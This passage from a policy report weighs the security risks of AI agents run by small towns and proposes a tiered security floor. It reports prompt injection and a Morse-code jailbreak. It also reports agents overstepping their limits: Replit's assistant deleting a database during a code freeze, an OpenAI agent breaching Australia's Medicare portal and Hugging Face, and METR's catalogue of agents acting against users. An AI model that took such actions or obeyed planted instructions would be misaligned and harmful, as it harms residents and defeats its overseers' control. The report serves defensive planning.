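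Deceptive email is a weaker match because the usual protections do less to protect an agent. MFA may still keep an attacker out after a phishing email gets a clerk's password, but it doesn't help when an email tricks the permit agent, which has already logged in. Training staff to spot suspicious messages doesn't help either if the agent reads them first. MFA is still worth having because it protects the people who can change the agent's settings.

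Unpatched software is also a risk with agents if the town runs the agent itself. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a flawed connector, downloaded more than 100,000 times, that links agents to a common type of database. Many of those downloads were probably repeats or tests, and Trend Micro sells security products. But a town can easily leave a small connector off its list of software, and Hackney's patching system missed whole devices.

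Backups help if an agent deletes the permit files, provided the agent couldn't delete the backups too. They help less if it alters a few records and nobody notices. Suppose the town keeps nightly backups for 30 days and discovers false entries 60 days after they were made. Every backup it still has would contain them. Even if the town had an older copy, restoring it would erase two months of genuine work. The town would need a history of each record that shows who changed it and what it contained before.

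### Where the comparison weakens

Many agents run in a vendor's cloud, where the vendor installs the updates, so the evidence on slow patching matters less for them. The town's identity settings matter more: which accounts exist, what each can open, and who may connect a new program to them. In Verizon's data, attackers get into public bodies far more often through exploited flaws than through credentials, but for hosted agents credentials could easily be the more common route.

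In Dallas, the Royal ransomware group spent weeks moving through the city's network. A thief with the key to a hosted agent could start copying records at once from any computer, unless the town had limited where the key works. In some systems, the key also keeps working after the employee who approved it changes their password.

Ransomware attackers eventually reveal themselves, as they did in Dallas and Nevada, but a deceived agent can leak or alter records while the permit office runs normally. The ransomware record therefore probably overstates how well towns would notice breaches involving agents.

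Updates also work differently. When researchers disclosed EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install, according to WitnessAI, an AI security company. But every county that ran its own SharePoint server had to patch that server separately.

The difference can be large. Suppose 100 towns run their own copies of a flawed program and each takes 43 days to patch, the median in Verizon's data. Their total exposure is 4,300 town-days. If one vendor hosts the program for all of them and fixes it in three days, the total is 300. But if the vendor takes 60 days, the total is 6,000, and no town can fix the flaw sooner. A town that knows about the flaw can only switch the agent off.

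### Breaches through deployed agents

Most published cases of harm through deployed agents come from companies, and some involve no attacker. Last Week in AI, an unsigned newsletter, reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed company code and user data to engineers who weren't authorised to see them. The incident lasted two hours. In July 2025, Replit's assistant deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. A town could suffer either kind of accident if its agent had broad permissions.

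Attackers have succeeded too. The industry analyst Arslan reviewed 20 incidents, including a cryptocurrency theft in which the attacker hid instructions in Morse code to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Arslan attributes most of the critical breaches to causes other than prompt injection. That would fit the weakest-deployer claim, which places much of the risk outside the model. But 20 selected incidents can't establish how common each cause is, and the categories are debatable, since the Morse code theft looks like prompt injection by the usual definition.

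METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, took 18 of them from its own tests and most of the rest from developers' publications. In none of the 44 did an agent effectively disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch them all, but a town with two IT staff may have no routine monitoring. The list can also include only incidents that somebody noticed, and METR can't rule out much more severe ones.

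There appears to be no published case in which an attacker breached a local government through the government's own agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because few local governments run agents and outsiders hear about only some breaches. Suppose 500 of them run an agent, each has a 1% chance of a breach through it in a year, and one breach in five becomes public. The expected number of public cases is

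*500 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1*

and there is a 37% chance of seeing none at all. If the yearly chance were 10%, the expected number would be ten, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in 20,000. With these invented figures, the lack of cases is good evidence against a very high risk but can hardly distinguish a 1% risk from no risk.

The estimate of one in five may be too optimistic. The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that only 35% of Australian government bodies told the national cybersecurity agency about at least half of their incidents in a year. A town could also report a leak without knowing that its agent had caused it.

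Another possible reason is that criminals haven't needed to attack agents yet. They can still get in through old passwords and unpatched servers, and ransomware gangs know how to turn that access into money. It is less obvious how a gang would profit from attacking a permit agent, although it could steal records and threaten to publish them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing prompt injection tools to target AI agents, so these attacks may increase.

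### The Australian Medicare portal

A public body can also suffer harm from an agent it never deployed. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

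The agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept a way back in.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the government had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network when it announced the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident's direct implications minor, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare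 breach* (Information Age, 2026).

The news took three months to reach the public:

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
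| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, and the national cybersecurity agency learns of the breach |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the Australian government about the breach, and its security team had known for at least the last 29. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre but learned of the breach from OpenAI's email.

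OpenAI has also been slow to notice other intrusions by its own agents. One spent days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI agents also reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding forum. If a leading AI developer can miss or misjudge its own agents' behaviour, a small town should not expect to notice everything its agent does.

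The Medicare breach has one important similarity to the older record: a flaw in a server open to the internet let an intruder in without a password, as in the SharePoint attacks. The Queenslander reports that the government ordered every department to replace ageing systems faster, which suggests it saw the breach partly as a problem of old technology.

A Spanish case also began with a familiar weakness. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. In both cases the agent was the intruder, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous a town's own agent would be.

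Rules on which customers may run agents would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI ran the agent itself. Services Australia could have prevented it by fixing the flaw beforehand, and could have learned of it a day and a half sooner if someone had been watching the inbox. A similar warning to the example town might go to a general mailbox, where a clerk could easily take it for spam.

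### Can AI help weak defenders?

Small institutions might gain more from AI than large ones because they are short of staff. An AI system could compare each day's notices of new software flaws with a list of the programs a town uses and pick out the few that matter. It could also watch the network at night. In Dallas, where staff took 50 minutes to identify a possible attack, an automated system might have started disconnecting servers within minutes.

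If an AI tool helped the slow town in the earlier example finish patching on day 7 instead of day 43, the town's chance of a break-in through that flaw would fall from 32% to 2%. The town would still need a complete list of its machines and time to test the patch.

There is good evidence that AI finds flaws for large software makers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in one release of its Firefox browser. This was roughly ten times as many as in previous AI-assisted efforts. Towns that use Firefox benefit, probably with little effort, because browsers usually update themselves.

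Server software is harder to update. In October 2026, Australian officials took several government websites offline for urgent patching after researchers used AI to find flaws in PHP, a popular programming language, Information Age reports. That was useful if the researchers found the flaws before criminals did. But each discovery also means another patch to install, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. A town that already can't keep up with patches could fall further behind.

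Evidence of results in small public institutions is much harder to find. Miller (2026), in *Cyberattackers are using AI. Local governments must, too*, argues that AI is already strengthening government security. Miller works for Dataminr, which sells AI tools for detecting threats. The column appears with a NASCIO survey finding that 23 states use AI in their cybersecurity operations and 21 more plan to within a year. The survey figure measures adoption, and a state could count after buying a single product. It doesn't show whether any state, let alone any town, stopped more attacks.

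Heaton recommends that local governments consider regular security tests that use AI to look for weaknesses. Strong Cities Network's *Understanding AI-Driven Threats to Local Governments and Social Cohesion* summarises a July 2026 briefing for representatives of 21 cities, at which a speaker had an AI model attack a fictional hospital website. The model ran several copies in parallel and quickly found a flaw that exposed patient records and payment details. The speaker acknowledged that the site was less secure than most municipal systems. A town could test its own website this way before a criminal attacks it, but its two IT staff would still have to fix any flaws the test found.

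Apparently no one has published a measurement of a town or school district patching faster, catching an intruder sooner or suffering fewer breaches because of AI. Many of these tools are new, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean they fail, but a town shouldn't count on their benefits to cancel out the risk of a permit agent.

Agents that defend a network can also add to the danger. One that installs patches or disconnects servers needs the broad permissions that make a deceived agent harmful. A safer start would be an agent that can only read, such as one that lists unpatched machines each morning and leaves staff to install the patches. It couldn't delete backups, though its list would still be valuable to an attacker.

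### Which parts of the record carry over?

The lessons about limiting access carry over best to agents. Narrow permissions, short-lived keys, a full list of accounts and a network divided into separate parts all restrict what an intruder can reach, whether it is a ransomware gang, a thief with an agent's key or an agent following planted instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which an AI model attacking divided or more complex networks frequently got stuck and needed human guidance. Newer models may get further, but such barriers should still slow them down.

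The ransomware record probably also predicts which towns will have trouble with agents. A town that doesn't know which old accounts it has is unlikely to keep track of its agent's keys, because the same two people look after both. If a vendor hosted the agent and gave it narrow permissions by default, the town's history would be a less reliable guide to its risk.

The frequency of ransomware attacks doesn't predict the frequency of attacks on agents. The latter depends on how many towns run agents, how well the current models resist planted instructions and whether criminals find a way to profit, all of which could change within a year. The earlier example, in which the permit agent raised the town's yearly risk from 5% to 7%, is therefore an assumption. The ransomware record doesn't show whether the increase should be 0.1, 2 or 10 percentage points.

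Some of the costs of ransomware carry over to agents. A town whose agent leaked thousands of residents' records could have to pay for lawyers and identity theft protection, as Columbus did. It would not need to rebuild its servers unless the intruder had also damaged them.

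## Who else is harmed when a weak deployer is breached?

A minimum security standard set from outside is easier to justify if a breach also harms neighbouring towns, state agencies or strangers, because a town has little reason to spend money on preventing other people's losses. If the losses stayed with the town and its residents, the standard would be hard to justify, since the town could reasonably say that the risks it takes with its own money are its own business.

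The $10,000 protection from the earlier example lowers the town's yearly risk by one percentage point, which is worth only $5,400 to the town on the lower estimate. If each attack would also cost outsiders $500,000, the protection saves them an average of $5,000 a year. The total benefit of $10,400 is slightly more than the cost, but the town still has no financial reason to buy the protection because almost half the benefit goes to others.

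### The economics of shared protection

How much the members of a group spend on a common defence depends partly on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), which builds on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three cases using the example of a walled city. If the strength of the wall depends on all the work its builders put in, safety depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best shot.

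In symbols, *xᵢ* is the effort of member *i*, and *F* is the protection the group ends up with:

*Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ*

*Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

*Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)*

The chance that the system keeps working is *P(F)*. If a working system is worth *vᵢ* to a member and each unit of effort costs it *cᵢ*, the member chooses the effort that maximises

*P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ*

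This formula includes the member's own benefit but not anyone else's, which is why members may spend too little.

For example, two towns share a records system that has a 20% chance of failing each year. A failure would cost the larger town $300,000 and the smaller one $150,000. Either town can buy protection packages at $10,000 a year, and each effective package halves the chance of failure.

Under total effort, every package helps protect both towns, whichever town buys it. The larger town buys two, which are worth $30,000 and $15,000 to it. A third would be worth $7,500 to the larger town and $3,750 to the smaller one, so neither buys it, although it would be worth $11,250 to them together.

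Under the weakest-link rule, only the lower of the two towns' efforts counts. The smaller town buys one package and stops, because a second would save it only $7,500. The larger town would like two but also stops at one, because a second would be wasted unless the smaller town bought one too. If both bought a second package, together they would spend another $20,000 and save another $22,500.

| Rule | What the towns buy separately | Chance of failure | Best for both together | Chance of failure |
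|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Larger town two, smaller town none | 5% | Three in total | 2.5% |
| Weakest link | One each | 10% | Two each | 5% |

The shortfall in the weakest-link case comes from the difference between the towns. If a failure cost each town $225,000, both would buy two packages, which is also the best choice for the pair. Varian proves more generally that identical members of a weakest-link group can reach the best level of protection without an outside rule. They can also end up with less protection if each expects the others to do little, but Varian considers the better outcome more likely.

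Experiments also suggest that people are fairly good at doing their part when everyone depends on the weakest member. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under best shot, where only the largest contribution counts. Their results strongly confirmed this. Free riding is therefore a poor explanation for some towns' weak defences. More likely, protection costs these towns more relative to what they gain, as it would for a town with two IT staff.

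Varian finds that a weakest-link system whose members face different costs becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. The paper's remedy is a standard of due care, under which a member must pay the others' losses if the system fails, unless that member met the standard. A security floor resembles this standard, although a town that can't afford the protection may not be able to pay the damages either.

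### Which rule fits agents?

None of the three rules applies to two towns that run separate agents. If an attacker copies one town's permit files, the other town's files are no easier to reach, so the total loss is the sum of each town's losses.

If several towns keep records in one database and any town's login opens all of them, protection depends on the weakest link. Detecting a new trick is closer to a total-effort problem, since an attacker who tries it on 100 towns is more likely to be noticed when more of them read their logs and report what they find. Improving the model is closer to a best-shot problem, because one good researcher can find a weakness that the supplier then fixes for everyone.

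Weak deployers can still account for most breaches without any such link. Suppose 1,000 organisations run agents on the same model. Of these, 900 have a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach and 100 have a 10% chance. The expected number of breaches is

*900 × 0.005 + 100 × 0.10 = 4.5 + 10 = 14.5*

so the weak tenth accounts for 10 of the 14.5.

| Change | Expected breaches a year | Breaches prevented |
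|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 0 |
| Weak group's chance falls from 10% to 2% | 6.5 | 8 |
| Strong group's chance falls from 0.5% to 0.25% | 12.25 | 2.25 |

Helping the weak group prevents more breaches and involves far fewer organisations. But the table doesn't measure how much harm each breach does, and the strong deployers may be larger. If a breach at a strong deployer did more than about 3.6 times as much damage as one at a weak deployer, halving the strong group's risk would prevent more harm.

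These invented figures show concentrated risk, but they don't prove there is a weakest link, because they would be the same if the 1,000 organisations had no connection with one another. In a weakest-link system, where one breach harms everybody, a minimum security standard would achieve very little. Even if it cut each weak member's annual chance of a breach to 2%, the annual chance of at least one breach somewhere would be 99.9%, assuming breaches are independent. Excluding all 100 weak members would lower it only to 99%. Separating the members' systems would help much more.

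### Shared IT providers: Texas, 2019

Early on 16 August 2019, ransomware struck more than 20 local governments in Texas at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Texas city coped after debilitating ransomware hack* reports that the attackers had broken into TSM Consulting Services, which provided the governments' technology. They then used screen-sharing and remote-administration software to take over clients' networks. SecurityWeek reports 23 confirmed victims, while ProPublica's *The New Target That Enables Ransomware Hackers to Paralyze Dozens of Towns* gives 22 cities and towns.

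Borger, a city of fewer than 13,000 people, couldn't process water payments or issue birth certificates. Another small city had to operate its water supply by hand. The police in Graham lost hundreds of body-camera videos, which could matter to anyone whose court case depended on one. The attack also temporarily disrupted Sheppard Air Force Base's access to a statewide police database. TSM's client list was among the encrypted files, so state officials had to telephone towns to find out which had been hit. One place said it was fine, then reported days later that it was a victim.

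The attackers demanded $2.5 million, and state officials knew of no payment. Smart Cities Dive (2019) reported that critical services were running again after about a week. Backups helped considerably. Borger restored its city files from a remote copy, but its police department had kept its data locally and couldn't open earlier incident reports.

The provider was the weak link here. A town could have patched all its own servers and still lost them, so a minimum security standard that applied only to towns would have limited the damage without preventing the attack. ProPublica reports that TSM supported more than 300 police agencies. It is unclear why its other clients escaped, and knowing what protected them would help determine what a town can do to protect itself.

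Small towns hire outside IT firms because they are cheaper than full-time staff, but some of these firms are very small. ProPublica describes a couple who looked after dental clinics' computers from their home. Less than three weeks after a ransomware attack, they announced that they were closing. If a similar firm set up permit agents for 30 towns and kept the access keys, a thief who breached the firm could reach all 30 towns' mailboxes.

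### Shared software: MOVEit, 2023

Governments and companies use MOVEit, a Progress Software product, to send large files. In late May 2023 a ransomware group called Cl0p began stealing data through a flaw in the software. The theft had started by 27 May, and Progress released a patch on 31 May, according to Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*. Even customers who installed every patch immediately were exposed for at least four days.

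By June 2024, Emsisoft had counted 2,773 organisations and 95.8 million people affected by the MOVEit breach, with some people counted more than once. About 39% of the organisations were in education. Many of the affected organisations had never bought MOVEit. Some were affected because their vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used it. A university could lose data through both its student-records service and its pension provider.

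MOVEit shows how far one flaw can spread through a common product, but not how much a weak customer harms others, because one customer's poor security did not open the next customer's server. The same is true of the 2025 breach at PowerSchool, which sells student-records software to school districts and lost the data of roughly 60 million students, according to ITIF. A hosted agent would carry a similar risk if its vendor kept many towns' records or keys in one place, however well each town secured its own systems.

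### Shared emergency systems: Vermont, 2026

Nearly all of Vermont's police forces use the Valcour dispatch and records system, and many fire and ambulance services rely on it too (Putman, 2026, *Vt. takes state records management and dispatch system offline after security incident*). Late on 16 November 2026, Valcour's maker, CrossWind Technologies, warned the state of a possible security incident. The state took Valcour offline the next morning and isolated the systems connected to it.

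DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) reports that officials had not said whether an intruder got in, or whether ransomware or data theft was involved. Flavin's *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* (2026) adds that the state's chief information officer had seen no evidence of a link to other recent incidents. The known harm therefore comes from the shutdown itself, which may still have been the right decision.

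Emergency calls kept working, but Valcour was still down in early December. Solsaa (2026), in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*, reports that police in Brattleboro were recording incidents by hand. Their chief said officers were responding as quickly as before but arrived knowing less about the situation and the people involved, which can make a call more dangerous. The state hoped to have a temporary system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January.

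When Suisun City lost its dispatch system, Solano County's dispatch centre could help. A Vermont police department had fewer sources of help because its neighbours had lost the same software. On a smaller scale, an October 2026 incident disrupted the phones of both a Nebraska city and its surrounding county, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (2026).

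Sharing a system also has advantages. One warning was enough to protect every department in Vermont. If there had been dozens of separate systems, someone would have had to notice a problem in each one.

### Connections to state networks

Counties log in to state systems to register voters, check driving records and look up warrants. An intruder in a county's network might try to use those connections, and states sometimes respond to a breach by cutting them.

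In April 2024, CISA told Coffee County, Georgia, about unusual activity on its network. The state then cut off the county's access to the voter registration system, according to CyberScoop's *Cyberattack hits Georgia county at center of voting software breach*. A state spokesman told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that officials had disconnected the county from all state systems before the county would acknowledge the problem. ABC17 News reports that there was no sign the attackers had entered the voter system.

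Dispatchers in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, temporarily lost access to driving records, criminal records and active warrants during a security incident, according to DysruptionHub's *Merrimack County, New Hampshire, cybersecurity incident disrupts police records access*. The loss of service affected the county's own staff and residents, and there is no evidence that an intruder moved from the county's systems into the state's.

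An agent could extend the confused deputy problem across such a connection. If the permit agent checks contractors' licences in a state database, a planted instruction might make it request other people's records. The state could reduce the danger by restricting the agent's login to licence numbers and expiry dates, and by limiting how many records it can request in an hour.

### Stolen access to the model

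Someone who steals the key to a town's AI model account can use the model to attack people with no connection to the town, and the town is charged for the usage. Illicit resellers sell attackers access to models, but it is unclear how much of that access comes from stolen customer keys. No published case appears to involve a key stolen from a local government.

For ordinary uses, one more stolen key may add little harm, because criminals can also run capable open models. A stolen key would matter more if a supplier reserved some functions for approved customers. That case comes closest to a true weakest link, because one key stolen from the least careful customer could undo the restriction for everyone. With 1,000 approved customers, at least one would probably lose a key eventually, even with a security floor. The supplier would therefore also have to watch for unusual use and give each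 customer only the functions it needs.

A town that uses a vendor's hosted agent may never hold a model key, which leaves the vendor to protect it. The town's mailbox may then be the greater danger to outsiders. An attacker who controls the permit inbox could send contractors a convincing request to pay their fees into a new bank account.

### Residents

Residents elect the council that buys the agent, and their taxes pay for recovery after a breach, so they are not complete outsiders even though they don't deploy the agent themselves. One could argue that they accepted the risk by voting and that a supplier should not overrule them.

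That argument is weak when applied to records. A shopper who distrusts a store can go elsewhere, but a homeowner who wants to build a porch has to give the plans to the town. Parents can't easily keep their children's details out of the school district's database, and the children can't vote. Voters also have little chance to judge a town's security before it fails.

Moving away may not protect people either. The MOVEit breach affected 6 million people in the files of Louisiana's Office of Motor Vehicles, according to Emsisoft, although the state has about 4.6 million residents. Some of the difference may be duplicate records, but the files probably included many people who had left the state and could no longer vote there.

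### How much of the harm spreads?

The cases suggest that most harm from a breach at a single town stays with the town and its residents, though published costs can't confirm this because they leave out other people's losses. Wider harm has usually started at a shared provider or product and spread to its customers. In Texas, a breach at one company reached at least 22 towns but not the state's own networks. There is much less evidence of intruders using one weak town to break into others, though investigators may not always trace stolen passwords or data that far.

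Ransom payments spread harm less visibly, by giving criminals a reason and the money to attack again. The US Justice Department seized $6.1 million that it traced to alleged ransom payments received by a man charged over the Texas attacks. None of that money is known to have come from the Texas towns, but other victims' payments may have helped the group keep operating.

The $10,000 protection is worth its cost only if each attack would cost people outside the town government at least $460,000, in addition to the $540,000 it is assumed to cost the town itself. The published cases give little reason to expect other institutions to lose that much when a small town's permit agent fails. But spread over 20,000 residents, $460,000 is only $23 each, and a closed town hall or a few hours spent dealing with stolen personal data could easily cost them that much.

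## What would a security floor require, and who could check it?

There appears to be no official security floor for towns that run AI agents, but the published guidance overlaps enough to build one from about eight controls. A software vendor could build several of these into its product. Others, such as working backups, can be checked only from inside the town, so a supplier would have to take the town's word or rely on an auditor.

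### What the published guidance asks for

In an appendix, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in four other countries give the most detailed list of what an organisation should have in place before it adds agents. It should have strong authentication and limit each permission to the exact records, actions and time that a task needs. It should use keys that expire when the job ends, run the agent in an isolated environment, and test its incident response plan. The agencies also want organisations to use only components they fully understand, which is hard for a town whose vendor may replace the model without notice.

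The appendix contains no patching deadline and nothing on backups. The agencies presumably expect organisations to have both already, since they advise treating agents as part of ordinary security. Small towns may not, so their security floor would have to include the basics.

The agencies also suggest considering simpler alternatives to an agent. In the example town, an online form that rejects an application until every required document is attached would do much of the permit agent's checking. The form has no model that a planted instruction could mislead. However, it would accept an unrelated photo uploaded as a site plan, which an agent might catch.

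OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) sets out five principles for companies:

- Give each agent an identity separate from that of the person it works for.
- Limit its authority to the task at hand.
- Treat everything it reads as untrusted.
- Enforce limits that hold even when the agent is mistaken, and record what it does.
- Plan each deployment around where the agent runs and what it can reach.

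OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices for a company and finds that a subscription is about to lapse. The agent may have permission to pay that vendor that amount, but renewing the subscription would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A spending limit would not prevent this, so OpenAI recommends requiring separate approval for new commitments.

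NVIDIA's test team ranks its recommended controls roughly by importance. Restricting who can use the agent comes first, followed by isolation, limits on outgoing connections, and protection for passwords and keys. Using a newer model comes last. The testers routinely got past defences that consisted of written instructions to the model or a second model checking the first. A permit office can restrict who gives the agent orders but not who sends it text, so the first control only partly suits it, and the office would depend more on the others.

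The Frontier Model Forum gives more weight to filters that try to detect attacks. It suggests combining them with hard limits, since hard limits alone may make an agent less useful. It also warns that people may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an "illusion of oversight".

The sharpest disagreement is over how much agents should do. The five countries' agencies would keep them to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, while OpenAI describes how a company can expand an agent's role as it gathers evidence that the limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in that view. But the agencies' rule is hard to apply in a town hall, where even a permit file may contain a phone number and a floor plan. The agencies' caution still seems the better starting point for a small town, because OpenAI is addressing companies with security teams that can gather such evidence.

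All of this guidance is too long for two people who also run a help desk. Ireland's national cybersecurity centre asked public bodies what help they wanted, and the answers included a checklist of "must have" controls (NCSC-IE, *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment*, 2026). Only 12 of the 77 people invited replied, and they came from government departments and agencies. A small town would probably need such a list even more.

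### Three levels for the example town

The following levels are an illustration, not an existing standard. They depend on tool access, because the same model could run at all three.

At Level 1, the agent drafts text from material a clerk gives it and can't open a mailbox or database. At Level 2, it can read internal records. At Level 3, it can change records or send money. Each level keeps the controls of the one below.

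| Control | Needed from | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| MFA on every staff login that can reach the agent | Level 1 | A thief with a clerk's password gives the agent orders |
| Human approval | Level 1 | A mistake or planted instruction takes effect before anyone sees it |
| Patching deadlines | Level 1 | An attacker uses a published flaw in the agent's software or the machine it runs on |
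| Separate agent identity | Level 2 | The agent's actions look like a clerk's in the logs, and staff can't shut off one without the other |
| Least privilege | Level 2 | A deceived agent opens tax or police records |
| Short-lived credentials | Level 2 | A stolen key still works weeks later |
| Logs the agent can't change | Level 2 | Nobody can tell what the agent read or sent |
| Tested backups and a history of each record | Level 3 | The town can't undo false or deleted entries |

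Level 1 requires little of the town because the clerk reads every draft before sending it. The main remaining dangers are that the clerk pastes in confidential records and that someone takes over the clerk's account.

A Level 2 agent in the permit office would read both private records and mail from strangers, which meets two of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal never to let one agent meet all three, so this agent would have no way to send data out and would leave its drafts for the clerk. It could still open each application, look up the property and list the missing documents. The clerk would update the file, which takes a few seconds, so Level 2 might keep most of the time saved.

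Logs also become important at this level. Going by OpenAI's minimum list, a useful entry shows who started the task, which agent did it, what the agent did, where the data went, who approved it, and what changed.

The permit agent as first described changes records, so it belongs at Level 3. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers, and advises placing such controls as close as possible to the system they protect. If the payment system blocks any transfer that the finance officer hasn't approved, a planted instruction can't move money just by misleading the model.

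Requiring approval for every change would be excessive, though. Staff can easily undo a change in a permit's status from "incomplete" to "received", but they may never recover a payment. A sensible floor might allow status changes with a daily spot check and require approval for every payment, deletion and issued permit. Based on the five agencies' advice, a town should probably not let an agent send money at all, and Tyler Technologies' terms already forbid it.

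The town would need backups even without an agent, because of ransomware. In Sophos's 2026 survey, 66% of victims whose files were encrypted used backups to recover data. The survey doesn't explain why the rest did not, but some may have had backups that failed. A Level 3 agent gives the town another reason to check that its backups work before it needs them.

Staff also need to know how to stop the agent and how to revoke its access, which OpenAI points out are separate steps. A thief may still be able to use a stopped agent's key, and revoking the key may not halt a job already under way. The two IT staff could practise both steps in an afternoon, and each should be able to do them alone in case the other is on holiday.

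An update can move an agent up a level without any decision by the town. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that only reads data today but gains the ability to change it in a later version. The vendor should leave such new abilities switched off until the town asks for them.

### Who can check each control?

The supplier usually sees the least, because the town buys through a vendor. How much the vendor sees depends on where the agent runs. If the town runs the agent on its own server, it controls the keys and access rules, and the supplier mainly processes whatever text the agent sends to the model. If the vendor hosts the agent, the vendor can enforce and check much more. So a supplier that wanted a security floor would probably have to require its vendors to apply it.

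The table assumes a hosted agent.

| Control | What the vendor can enforce or see | What the town would have to declare | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | MFA on the vendor's own login page | Whether email and remote access also have it | Compare the list of all accounts with the list of those using MFA |
| Separate identity | One login for each agent | Whether staff also use that login | Look for its use on staff computers |
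| Least privilege | The permissions the town grants through the vendor's product | What the agent's database login can open | Use that login to try to open a tax record |
| Short-lived credentials | Expiry of keys the vendor issues | Whether an old database still needs a permanent password | Try a key that should have expired |
| Human approval | Whether someone clicked "approve" | Whether the clerk read the draft | Put errors in test drafts and count how many the clerk catches |
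| Logs | A complete record stored out of the agent's reach | Whether anyone reads it | Trigger a harmless alert and wait for a response |
| Tested backups | Nothing, unless the vendor also hosts the records | When staff last restored a file | Watch them restore one |
| Patching deadlines | Updates on the vendor's own servers | The state of machines in town hall | Scan the network |

Most of what a vendor could provide by default is in the first column. A new permit agent could arrive with read-only access, keys that expire within an hour, a block on unknown web addresses and a rule that a person must send every reply. This is better than relying on two busy IT staff to add these protections, because they would have to do extra work to remove them.

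The Frontier Model Forum and Tyler Technologies assign responsibility for security differently. The Forum lists least privilege, isolation, monitoring and logs among the measures for the company that serves an agent to users, while Tyler's terms leave permissions and monitoring to the town. Where one vendor serves hundreds of towns, the Forum's division seems more practical for anything the vendor can set once for all of them.

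Defaults can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may push people towards tools with less oversight. NCSC-IE found that 11 of the 12 Irish respondents were worried about staff using AI without authorisation. If the approved agent needs five clicks for every application, a clerk may start pasting applications into a personal chatbot account, where the town has no controls.

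A vendor can't see a forgotten account elsewhere on the town's network, an old service account that works on every server, or a backup that nobody has tried to restore. The first two resemble the weaknesses that attackers used in Hackney and Dallas, so even excellent product defaults would leave serious gaps.

The town could cover those gaps on paper by signing a declaration. This takes little effort, but the person signing may not know the answer. Even a true answer can mislead. Hackney, for example, could have truthfully said that it had a patching system. A false declaration might also leave the town worse off after a breach if the vendor or an insurer used it to refuse responsibility.

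Outside auditors are better placed to find such mistakes. *Visualizing Security Posture* (Stocchetti and Boell, 2026) lists several schemes, including GovRAMP, which authorises vendors that sell to state and local governments, and SOC 2, an independent review of how a company handles data. These schemes assess the vendor, so one audit can serve all its customers.

Auditing the towns themselves would take far more work. If an audit took three days, checking 1,000 towns a year would take 3,000 days, or about 14 full-time auditors. Checking a random 5% each year would take 150 days, less than a year's work for one auditor, but the average town would then wait 20 years between visits. Ireland may test a broader approach, since NCSC-IE expects certification under CyFun, a tiered security framework, to become available there in 2027. CyFun covers cybersecurity in general, but many of its controls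 also apply to AI systems.

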